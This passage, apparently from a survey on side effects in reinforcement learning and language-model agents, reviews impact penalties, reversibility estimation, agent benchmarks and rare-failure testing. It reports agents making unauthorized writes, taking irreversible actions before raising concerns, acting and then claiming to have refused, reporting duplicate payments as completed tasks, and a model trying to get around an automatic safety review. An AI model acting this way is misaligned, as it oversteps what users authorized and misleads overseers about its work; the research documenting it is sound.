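Even with rollouts, a penalty can fail to give an agent a reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open its front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent receives a penalty for opening the door, but closing the door afterwards does not remove the penalty. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving it open adds no further penalty.

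If the penalty compared outcomes with inaction from the start of the episode, closing the door would be worthwhile, because the vase is whole in that baseline. But this comparison would also bring back offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues propose correcting the task reward instead. If the conveyor-belt agent were rewarded for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than once for lifting it, it would lose reward by putting the vase back. They think it is reasonable to ask this of the designer, since keeping the vase intact is the task.

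Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it leads to disaster. In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent is driving along a winding road and would soon crash if it did nothing. Spilling coffee in the car adds little to the damage that crash would cause, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define in advance for every task.

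### Tests in SafeLife

Most of these gridworlds have dozens of states and one possible side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead used SafeLife, which has billions of states. SafeLife, introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), is a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent moves through patterns of live cells and can disturb them just by coming close.

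The agent earned reward for building gray patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. The reward ignored green cells, so Turner and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent. They used a single auxiliary reward. After the agent had wandered at random for 100,000 steps, a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward.

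The table compares the penalized agents with agents that PPO trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Reward | Side effects relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

Agents with a simpler penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks but earned less reward in all of them. When new cells appeared at random, these agents usually earned no reward. The simpler penalty applies to moving a crate even if the agent can move it back, while attainable utility preservation penalizes easily reversed changes only slightly.

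The higher rewards are surprising, because a penalty cannot raise the best achievable task reward. SafeLife's creators had speculated that avoiding side effects must hurt performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of optimal policies but not of the imperfect ones that training finds, and they suspect the penalty happened to guide learning. They also could not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, even though more had helped in the gridworlds. This result weakens the argument that random goals reliably substitute for the designer's.

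The results in the table come from the same levels the agents trained in. In a separate experiment on the first task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although they stayed below PPO's. The penalty also does not prevent serious mistakes during training, before the agent has learned to avoid them.

### Choosing β

Too large a penalty makes the agent useless. In SafeLife, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

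The early gridworld results partly avoid this difficulty. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden performance score that accounted for the side effect. A designer with such a score could train on it directly. The results therefore show that a suitable β exists in each environment, but not that a designer could find it without that score.

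The 2020 paper suggests a more practical rule, which is to choose the highest β that still lets the agent complete its task. The designer doesn't need a list of side effects, and starting with a high β and lowering it gradually reduces the risk of damage during the search. The rule doesn't help when no suitable β exists. With relative reachability and three eggs, for example, the designer would stop just below 1.14, and the agent would still break the vase.

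*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ of attainable utility preservation with one that adjusts during use, and provides formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also allows other scoring functions in place of the auxiliary returns. An acceptable rate of violations is easier to discuss than a value of λ, but the guarantees cover only the effects that the scoring function detects.

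### Future tasks and the return of values

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives a reason for preserving options, which is that someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards. When the current task ends, the agent receives an extra reward of

β × average over possible future tasks of γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps that the future task would take from the present state. It also receives a small share of this reward at each earlier step. If putting flowers in the vase would take 10 steps and γ = 0.99, that task contributes 0.90 to the average while the vase is whole and nothing once it is broken.

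This reward alone encourages the agent to interfere, because a customer who eats the sushi rules out every future task that involves it. The paper therefore replaces N with the number of steps needed from the present state or from the inaction baseline, whichever is larger. A task that would have become impossible anyway then earns nothing, whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, following the baseline policy is optimal for an agent with no task reward. In that case the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

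The future-task reward was compared with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The latter protected a vase when the agent could reach its goal without any irreversible action, but it failed in the box puzzle and in a game where collecting coins was irreversible. In that game, the agent got every box stuck to reach the coins faster. Calculating the future-task reward exactly prevented these side effects but ran out of memory with three boxes. With a neural-network approximation, the agent still got about one of the three boxes stuck per episode. Including the baseline in the approximation reduced the agent's interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

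The proof does not cover chance events. Suppose a person walks in and knocks over the vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should not interfere when this happens, but it should avoid breaking the vase the rest of the time, so the baseline has to match what would have happened on that occasion. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do this outside a simulator.

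A deeper objection is that the choice of states or future tasks already reflects values. Suppose the description of the shelf also records whether the dust on it is undisturbed. There are then eight states, and disturbing the dust rules out four of them, so it incurs a penalty of 0.5β, the same as breaking the vase. If the description leaves out the vase, breaking it incurs no penalty and the tie returns. The penalty also misses harms that make no physical arrangement unreachable, such as reading a private letter and putting it back.

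Krakovna and colleagues reply that defining possible future tasks is simpler than listing side effects, and suggest learning from human feedback which ones matter. Their approach still needs human judgment, but less than a complete list of side effects would.

When the likely tasks are known, the method becomes ordinary planning. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) gives an example in which a robot must clear a block out of the way before placing another. A planner that considers only the current task puts the unwanted block in a blue region, which must be empty for the next task. A planner that also estimates the effort of future tasks puts the block elsewhere, though this takes slightly more effort now.

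### Learning which actions are irreversible

All of these penalties depend on knowing what the agent could still reach, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. Another approach is to learn from experience which actions the agent can undo.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu et al., 2017) trains two policies together, one to attempt the task and one to return everything to the starting state. Before the task policy takes each action, the program estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. In one gridworld, the agent could complete its task at either of two goals but could return from only one. Both goals gave the same task reward, and the reset policy broke the tie by blocking the way to the one the agent could not return from.

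In a simulated pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. On a simulated cheetah running near a cliff, it earned more reward with at most a tenth as many resets. But the reset policy can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after encountering that state or a similar one. The method also treats all irreversible outcomes as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

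Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, instead learn a number h for each state that tends to rise as time passes. Training rewards increases in h from one state to the next and penalizes large changes in either direction. When an agent walks back and forth, the increases and decreases cancel, so h stays level. When it breaks a vase, no later decrease cancels the increase. The resulting penalty is

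β × max(0, h(new state) − h(old state)).

In a small grid with several vases, h rose by about the same amount for each vase the agent broke. The penalty for breaking the second or tenth vase would therefore be about as large as for the first, unlike with relative reachability.

This h depends on whose behavior it is trained on. If trained on recordings of a craftsman repairing broken pottery, it could learn that vases tend to become whole. Rahaman and colleagues therefore used random actions, which rarely repair anything but also explore complicated environments poorly. In another test they added a clock to the state, and h increased at every step. Under a penalty based on that h, the agent would lose reward just for continuing, which can make ending the episode early the best choice.

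Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, instead learn from the agent's own changing behavior by training a classifier to tell which of two observations came first. If the classifier gives one order a probability near 1, the change between the observations is probably irreversible. They prove that the agent's chance of returning to the earlier state under its current policy is at most twice the probability the classifier gives to the reverse order. For example, if that probability is 2 percent, the chance of returning is at most 4 percent.

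The guarantee is much weaker when undoing an action takes skill. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, one push against a wall takes 17 moves to undo. If the agent chooses at random among four moves at each step, the theory only ensures that the estimate for such a push is above about 3 in 100 billion, so the push could look irreversible. In practice, the classifier closely matched the true answers, and a penalty based on it helped an agent solve all 1,000 test levels.

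In another of their environments, the agent earns the same reward for reaching a goal whether it walks over grass, which it ruins, or along a stone path. Without a penalty it was indifferent between the routes, and with the penalty it kept to the path. A stricter version rejected any action whose estimated reversibility was below 0.2. With this version, which first learned from recordings of random behavior, the agent ruined no grass at any point in training but learned the task more slowly. Grinsztajn and colleagues recommend the strict version where irreversible actions are never acceptable, and the penalty where the task may justify such actions.

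*Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ × (1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is the estimated reversibility of an action. It also adds a rollback operation, meant to keep poor and possibly irreversible transitions from spreading errors through what the agent learns.

A designer who already knows which actions are unacceptable can penalize them directly. *RLVP* (2026) does this for actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command. Because an agent can escape a penalty by doing nothing, as the SafeLife agent did, *RLVP* keeps the reward for completing the task and adds credit for complying with the rules. It also starts training with a few demonstrations of compliant behavior. Without the credit and demonstrations, training did not reliably produce agents that both completed the task and avoided the prohibited actions.

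## Language-model agents that finish the task and cause unrequested changes

A program can check whether an agent ran a forbidden command, but many unwanted changes come from permitted commands. An agent that answers email must be able to send email, and one that writes code must be able to delete files. Whether a message or deletion is a side effect depends on what the user asked for. Many tests check only whether the requested result exists at the end, so an agent that also changed something else gets the same score as one that didn't.

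*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example from SABench, its benchmark for agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. The user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a software timeout. The agent replies to the client, then adds an unrequested comment to an open ticket about the complaint. Four of the 11 language models tested did this. A checker that looks only for the reply passes the run. If training used that checker as its reward, the agent would earn the same reward with or without the extra comment.

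### Checking every write

Each of SABench's 201 tasks has a request, a starting state, a set of goal conditions for the final state, and a list of the writes (changes to the state) that the user authorized. After a run, a program does the following:

1. It extracts every tool call that successfully changed something, and notes what changed and whether anyone outside the workspace could see it.
2. It replays these writes on the starting state and checks the goal conditions.
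3. It compares the writes with the authorized list and flags any that are not on it. The one exception is marking a message as read while handling it.

The program does not use a language model as a judge, so anyone with the record of a run can reproduce the result.

The goal conditions describe only the requested result, so a change they don't mention cannot affect the score. A stricter checker could detect the ticket comment by comparing the whole final state with the expected one. But it could still miss a change the agent later reversed. If an agent cancels a meeting and then recreates it, the calendar may look the same as before, although everyone invited has received a cancellation. The record of tool calls contains both changes.

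### Success rates and unauthorized writes

The 11 models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agents made unauthorized writes in 15.2 percent of runs, and in about half of those cases someone outside the workspace could see the change. They met the goal in 89.2 percent of runs, and 12.8 percent of these successful runs also contained an unauthorized write.

The last figure is much lower for clear requests. In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two messages match. The agent should ask which one, so these tasks have no goal conditions, and every run counts as successful by default. The ambiguous tasks account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with unauthorized writes. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs included an unauthorized write, or 4.1 percent (95 percent confidence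 interval 2.2 to 6.4).

On these unambiguous tasks, a final-state check would still reject 85 of the 145 runs with unauthorized writes, because those 85 were among the 239 runs that failed to meet the goal. It would pass the other 60.

On SABench's ambiguous tasks, the goal score is the same whether the agent asks or guesses, but a training reward could wrongly favor guessing. Suppose the reward is 1 for forwarding the right email and 0 for anything else, and asking a question ends the episode. Guessing between two messages then earns 0.5 on average, while asking earns nothing. The incentive at Cursor was the reverse, since asking could earn more than a risky edit. All the models in SABench had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they made a change without asking in 38.8 percent of the runs with ambiguous tasks.

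On SABench, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in similar shares of runs (87.6 and 88.1 percent), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized writes in 23.9 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent. This resembles underspecification, in which models with equally good test scores can behave differently in other ways. However, these two models differ in much more than a random seed, and SABench tests only finished models. The results show that a model can have a high success rate and still often make unauthorized writes, but not that a training objective caused those writes.

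The rates also depend on which writes the benchmark counts. A human assistant might reasonably update the ticket. When three people judged 106 possible writes without seeing the benchmark's labels, they reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority judgment matched the benchmark on 72 of the other 78. Counting only writes visible outside the workspace lowers the overall rate from 15.2 to 7.6 percent.

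### Acting first and refusing afterwards

Sometimes an agent should not carry out a request. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognize these cases, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. To pass a pair, an agent must do the sound task and refuse or ask a question on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

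The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6 percent of the sound tasks but only 59.1 percent of the tasks they should have declined.

Liu and colleagues checked the agent's tool calls with a program and its final reply with a language model. In 2.6 percent of the runs where the agent should have declined, it took the action and then told the user it had refused. A judge that read only the reply would pass these runs. GPT-5.1 acted and then claimed to have refused in about one in ten tasks that involved changing something.

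The order of actions matters when one of them is hard to undo. In a task with contradictory rebooking instructions, seven models canceled the user's flight before they pointed out the contradiction. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. A check of the final state would miss these attempts, and so would SABench's check, because it ignores failed tool calls.

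The models declined tasks that would change something about as often (58.5 percent) as tasks that would only produce a report (61.8 percent), so they showed no extra caution before making changes, some of which were irreversible. In 74 percent of the failures on tasks where the problem came to light during the run, the agent continued after a tool result had revealed the problem, so missing information does not explain most of these failures.

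### Errors that remain after the task succeeds

An agent that has made an unwanted change may still be able to repair it. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents made during existing benchmarks and saved the environment's state just after each one. Twelve models then continued from those states with one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan. A run counted as a complete recovery if the agent corrected the error, left protected data intact and finished the task. Where the environment included a user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error.

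The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16 percent of runs without help and 27 percent of runs with a plan. These rates include runs with errors that no available action could repair and runs with errors that had no known repair. Dokme and colleagues had shown that some errors from the two environments were repairable. On those errors, the best model recovered completely in 54 percent of runs with a plan.

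In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, 84 continued runs passed the task's own tests, but in 40 of them the agent left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, uncorrected. The tests gave the same result whether or not the agent repaired the damage, so a reward based on them would be the same in both cases.

Telling models about an error made little difference to whether they corrected it. In simulated telecom and banking tasks, models corrected the error in 9 of 455 runs without help, 11 when told there was an error, and 14 when also told which action was wrong. When given a repair plan, they corrected it in 54. Most of the models apparently needed to know how to fix the error as well as where it was.

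Some errors caused lasting damage that could only have been prevented before the agent acted. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. In all nine runs where they could identify the exact point, it was the erroneous action itself. In 14 others, the agent could still have repaired the error at the end of the run.

### What OpenAI measured and trained

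A coding agent asked to "clean the folder" can run commands that permanently delete files. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while the models were working. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during GPT-5.2-Codex's reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model if it did not revert them.

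OpenAI reports the tendency but doesn't trace it to an earlier reward. If that reward depended only on whether the code worked, keeping an edit and reverting it would score the same whenever the code worked either way. If the edit broke the code, reverting it would score higher, and the new reward would have to outweigh that advantage.

On OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, four successive Codex models, ending with GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 0.66, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76. The models also differ in other ways, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the new reward.

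Later releases did not improve steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June as the company's new flagship. In OpenAI's tests of coding agents, GPT-5.6 exceeded the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, including by taking or attempting actions that nobody had requested, although the rates were low. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or losing data.

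Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary, reports that Astra generated about half as many high-severity flags for misaligned behavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra never tried to get around an automatic safety review, while Sol did so at a rate of 5 percent. These comparisons cannot show which part of training made the difference. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the suspected cause.

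### Training on right and wrong tool calls

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, ran controlled experiments on small models in a simulated office they built. Each tool's declared effect is either to only compute something, read data, make a correctable change, or do something destructive, such as deleting an event or sending an email. A program checks whether the agent asked the user before each destructive action.

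Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters completed 53 percent of the office tasks and took 94 destructive actions without asking across 498 tasks. After learning to imitate correct runs, it completed 99 percent, and the unconfirmed actions practically disappeared. In an online shop whose tools the model had never seen, the training raised its success rate from 74 to 83 percent, but unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds also rose, from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks.

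This seems to be because the training examples fit two rules equally well: "ask before deleting an event or sending an email" and "ask before anything irreversible". Only the second rule covers a purchase. The model's training input did not include the declared effects, and Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model associated asking with particular tool names. They then added the effects to the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated examples, but this reduced the unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19.

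They also trained on negative examples, pairing a correct next step with a wrong one from the same point in a run, such as deleting an event when the agent should have asked. They compared three ways of learning from these pairs with a control that received the same amount of extra training on correct examples only. All three reduced success on new tasks. In the shop, success was 12 to 21 percentage points lower than the control's.

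One of the three methods, direct preference optimization, did make the model more careful. This method, which trains a model to prefer the correct step over the wrong one, cut unconfirmed destructive actions in the shop from 24 to 5, but success fell from 84 to 67 percent.

Negative examples can also discourage correct actions that resemble the wrong ones. Some training pairs penalized completing office tasks one at a time when a single call could complete them all. After training with a method that suppresses the wrong steps, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96 to 30 percent.

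Training a model to decline requests also did not make it ask for confirmation before acting. In another version, Kovalenko and Redchych added examples in which the available tools could not fulfill the request and the model correctly declined. The model became better at recognizing such requests, but its unconfirmed actions in the shop rose to 64. The experiments covered models with up to 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may generalize better.

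### The cost of asking first

Developers can also tell an agent to ask before it makes changes, which requires no retraining. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two instructions on 115 tasks, including all 45 ambiguous ones. The other 70 involved linked records or several tools. The "confirm" instruction required the agent to ask before changing anything outside the workspace or anything the user had not named. The "preview" instruction required it to list its planned changes before making them.

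| Model | Instruction | Runs with unauthorized writes | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None added | 18.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Confirm | 5.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Preview | 13.0% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None added | 25.2% | 93.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Confirm | 12.2% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Preview | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | None added | 24.3% | 97.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Confirm | 7.0% | 84.3% |
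| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Preview | 13.0% | 95.7% |

For GPT-5.4, the confirm instruction prevented unauthorized writes in 15 runs but left 19 more goals unmet. Because the 45 ambiguous tasks always count as successes, all 19 came from the other 70 tasks, where success fell from 93 to 66 percent. The test does not simulate the rest of the conversation. A real user could answer the agent's question and let it continue, so fewer goals would probably go unmet in practice. The preview instruction lowered success less, but it significantly reduced unauthorized writes only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

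Some models also ask unnecessary questions. Without either instruction, they asked a question instead of completing an unambiguous task in 2.6 to 17.3 percent of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked these questions most often and had the lowest rate of unauthorized writes, 5.5 percent. An agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counted only unauthorized writes.

If an agent asks questions frequently, users can also stop reading them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without approval. In 31, which may overlap with those 80, the approval request did not make the command's effect clear.

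### Labeling actions by whether they can be undone

An agent could interrupt the user less often if it asked only about actions that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes for this purpose in *Can You Undo It?*, from R0 to R4. R0 calls only read data. The agent can undo an R1 action exactly, while an R2 action leaves a limited difference that the user accepts. R3 and R4 cover more serious cases. R4 includes sending information to outsiders and is the default for any unfamiliar call.

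An action belongs in R1 only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Relative reachability does not normally account for what outsiders have seen.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. It would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. A simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have triggered 1,895, so the finer labels did not reduce the number of requests in these runs. Both counts are hypothetical, because no agent ran with the labels in place.

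Assigning the labels also takes judgment. The system has draft labels for 536 tools. One author reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, and 75 of the new ratings matched the draft while 67 were stricter. Many disagreements depended on assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

Even a successful undo can erase changes that someone else has made in the meantime. If an agent edits a file, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy, the paragraph disappears. In one of the tests, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, yet the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A penalty for differences from the starting state would favor this deletion, as it favored taking the sushi away from the customer.

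### Holding changes for review

A filesystem can make many changes reversible by delaying them. Zhong and colleagues built one called YoloFS, which stores an agent's changes separately and leaves the original files untouched. The agent sees and works with the changed version. When it finishes, the user reviews the changes and decides whether to keep them.

After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something went wrong. Some actions, such as reading a password, cannot be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before allowing access to a file. Its rules apply to files instead of commands, because an agent blocked from using the usual delete command could still delete the same file with a Python program.

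Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, the Claude Code agent allowed the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the remaining 3, the changes looked like part of the job. For example, the agent accepted a deployment script that copied the source code and then deleted the original folder. The user could still save the original files, but only by noticing the problem during the final review.

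The agent had no extra training and no instruction to look for damage. In the eight tasks it corrected, it had lacked information about what the command did, so its earlier failures are not evidence that its training objective gave no weight to deleted files. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and damage may be harder to spot in a long list of changes.

On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS also cut Claude Code's approval requests from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4. Claude Code succeeded on 99 percent of the tasks with YoloFS and 98 percent without it.

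A filesystem cannot hold back a payment the agent has already sent to another company. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied what happens when a payment request times out and the agent doesn't know whether it went through. If the payment went through and only the reply was lost, the agent can look up the payment and avoid sending it again. The strongest models created duplicates in 0.5 percent of these cases. If the request is still on its way, the agent finds no payment, tries again and may charge the customer twice. The same models created duplicates in 56 percent of these cases.

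Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent these duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request and process it only once. When every tool that made changes accepted these keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent, with no change to the models.

Li counts a duplicate charge even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer still paid twice for a time. The agents' reports were unreliable for detecting these errors, since in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

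## Training and testing on rare events

A checker that recognizes every duplicate payment can catch only the ones that happen during testing. If a vase is within a robot arm's reach in one episode out of 1,000, an arm that always breaks the vase loses only 0.001 of expected return. It also has a 37 percent chance of completing a 1,000-episode test without breaking one. An event that happens once in 10 million requests will probably not appear in a test of 100,000, but it will happen about 100 times on average in a service that handles a billion. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, warn that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

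### What a clean test shows

If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in N episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test:

p ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 1,000 clean episodes, the failure rate could still be 0.3 percent. By the same formula, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an event that happens once in 10,000.

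*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 930. In the paper's own example, a coding model sometimes compares two secret tokens in a way that leaks information. Tests of 2,000 responses usually found no failures either before or after security training, so they could not show whether the training had helped. Finding out took a few hundred thousand responses.

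In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of including a fall, which is more than the training took. They also compared 50 versions of the agent from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so they tied.

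### Comparing copies that differ only in seed

Once testers have an event in mind, they can check directly whether the objective leaves behavior there undetermined:

1. Train several copies of the system, changing only the random seed.
2. Confirm that the copies earn practically the same score on an ordinary test.
3. Put every copy into the event many times and compare what they do.

Different behavior among copies with equal scores suggests a tie, but agreement among a few copies is weak evidence against one. If ten copies of the arm all leave a reachable vase intact, up to 26 percent of training runs could still produce an arm that breaks it, by the exact version of the 3/N calculation.

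This procedure comes from D'Amour and colleagues' study of underspecification. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in random seed. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict how it would rank on the pixelated ones.

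Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar pattern in speech recognition. They adapted the same pretrained model six times, each with a different seed. The six copies' error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on more varied recordings. The copy that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the others. Training on more data from more varied sources reduced the seed's effect on gaps between demographic groups but did not eliminate it.

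Differences between copies can also come from testing each one too few times. Ginjala and colleagues checked for this by nearly quadrupling one of their test sets. Sampling uncertainty shrank ninefold, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

The seed's effect depends on the stage of training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the prompts a safety-trained model fails on depend much more on its pretraining run than on its pretraining data, and hardly at all on the seed of its later training.

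Sampling many answers from one model is not a substitute for retraining it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed information from coding tasks so that several interpretations became possible. On 50 to 73 percent of the altered tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model and the alteration, all ten sampled programs behaved the same way. The programs for each of these tasks followed a single interpretation, so sampling did not reveal the ambiguity.

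Seeds also matter when designers compare two objectives, such as one with a vase penalty and one without. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three copies with each of two rewards, and results varied more between copies than between rewards. For one reward, the measured effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Two designers who each trained a single copy with different seeds could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions.

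### Starting episodes just before the event

Suppose the arm breaks a reachable vase 10 percent of the time. Its overall rate is then

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Testers who wait for this to happen need about 30,000 episodes, but if they start every episode with the vase within reach, they need only 29 for the same 95 percent chance of seeing a break. They can measure how often a vase is within reach separately and multiply. The starting positions have to be realistic, though. If the arm starts at rest in the test but normally passes the vase at speed, the 10 percent may be wrong.

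Uesato and colleagues tried a simple version of this by rerunning the starting positions that had led to falls during training. The median humanoid agent fell after about 10,000 episodes instead of 110,000. But one of the five agents did not fall from any of these positions. An agent can learn to handle the starting positions it failed on and still fall from others.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test, and let cᵢ be 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

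(1/n) × sum of cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the testers put the vase within reach in half of 1,000 episodes. Each of those episodes has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the rest have a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the arm breaks the vase in 50 of the 500 episodes where it can, the estimate is

50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001,

which is the true rate. The standard error is about 14 percent of that. Ordinary testing would need around 530,000 episodes to be as precise.

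The estimate is right on average as long as q is above zero wherever a failure is possible, but a failure that the test rarely produces can distort it badly. If the arm also drops the glass once in the other 500 episodes, that one failure adds about 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times as much as all 50 broken vases. If the arm never drops the glass in those episodes, the estimate omits that kind of failure.

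Uesato and colleagues proved that the most efficient test samples each start x in proportion to p(x) × √f(x), where p(x) is the normal probability of x and f(x) is the chance of failing from it. If two starts are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to lead to failure, the test samples that one 10 times as often. Using this rule with estimates of f, they needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95 percent confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

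For language models, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes harmful answers more common by adjusting the model's activations. It can also switch back to the unmodified model partway through an answer, which makes the test more like ordinary use and the estimate less noisy. But *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that importance sampling will probably fail if nobody can find inputs that cause the behavior. It instead proposes fitting a probability distribution to the model's activations and calculating how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce the rare output. This avoids searching for such inputs, but it depends on the fitted distribution being accurate far from the data.

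### Adversarial search

Testers who only want an example of a failure can search for one, but this is hard when the final agent almost never fails, because there are few failures to guide the search. Uesato and colleagues therefore used data from earlier, weaker versions of the agent to train a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from each starting condition. Their search samples many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

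With the predictor, finding a failure took 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for the median humanoid, and the expected time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For a simulated racing car, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If late training introduced a new way of falling, the predictor could direct the search away from it.

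Finding a failure by search does not show how often it would occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that optimizing for a failure can find cases too rare ever to come up, and can also miss failures that matter. PhyFu's search for simulator errors has the same limitation, since it shows that an engine can go wrong but not how often a robot would encounter the error.

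### Forecasting from near misses

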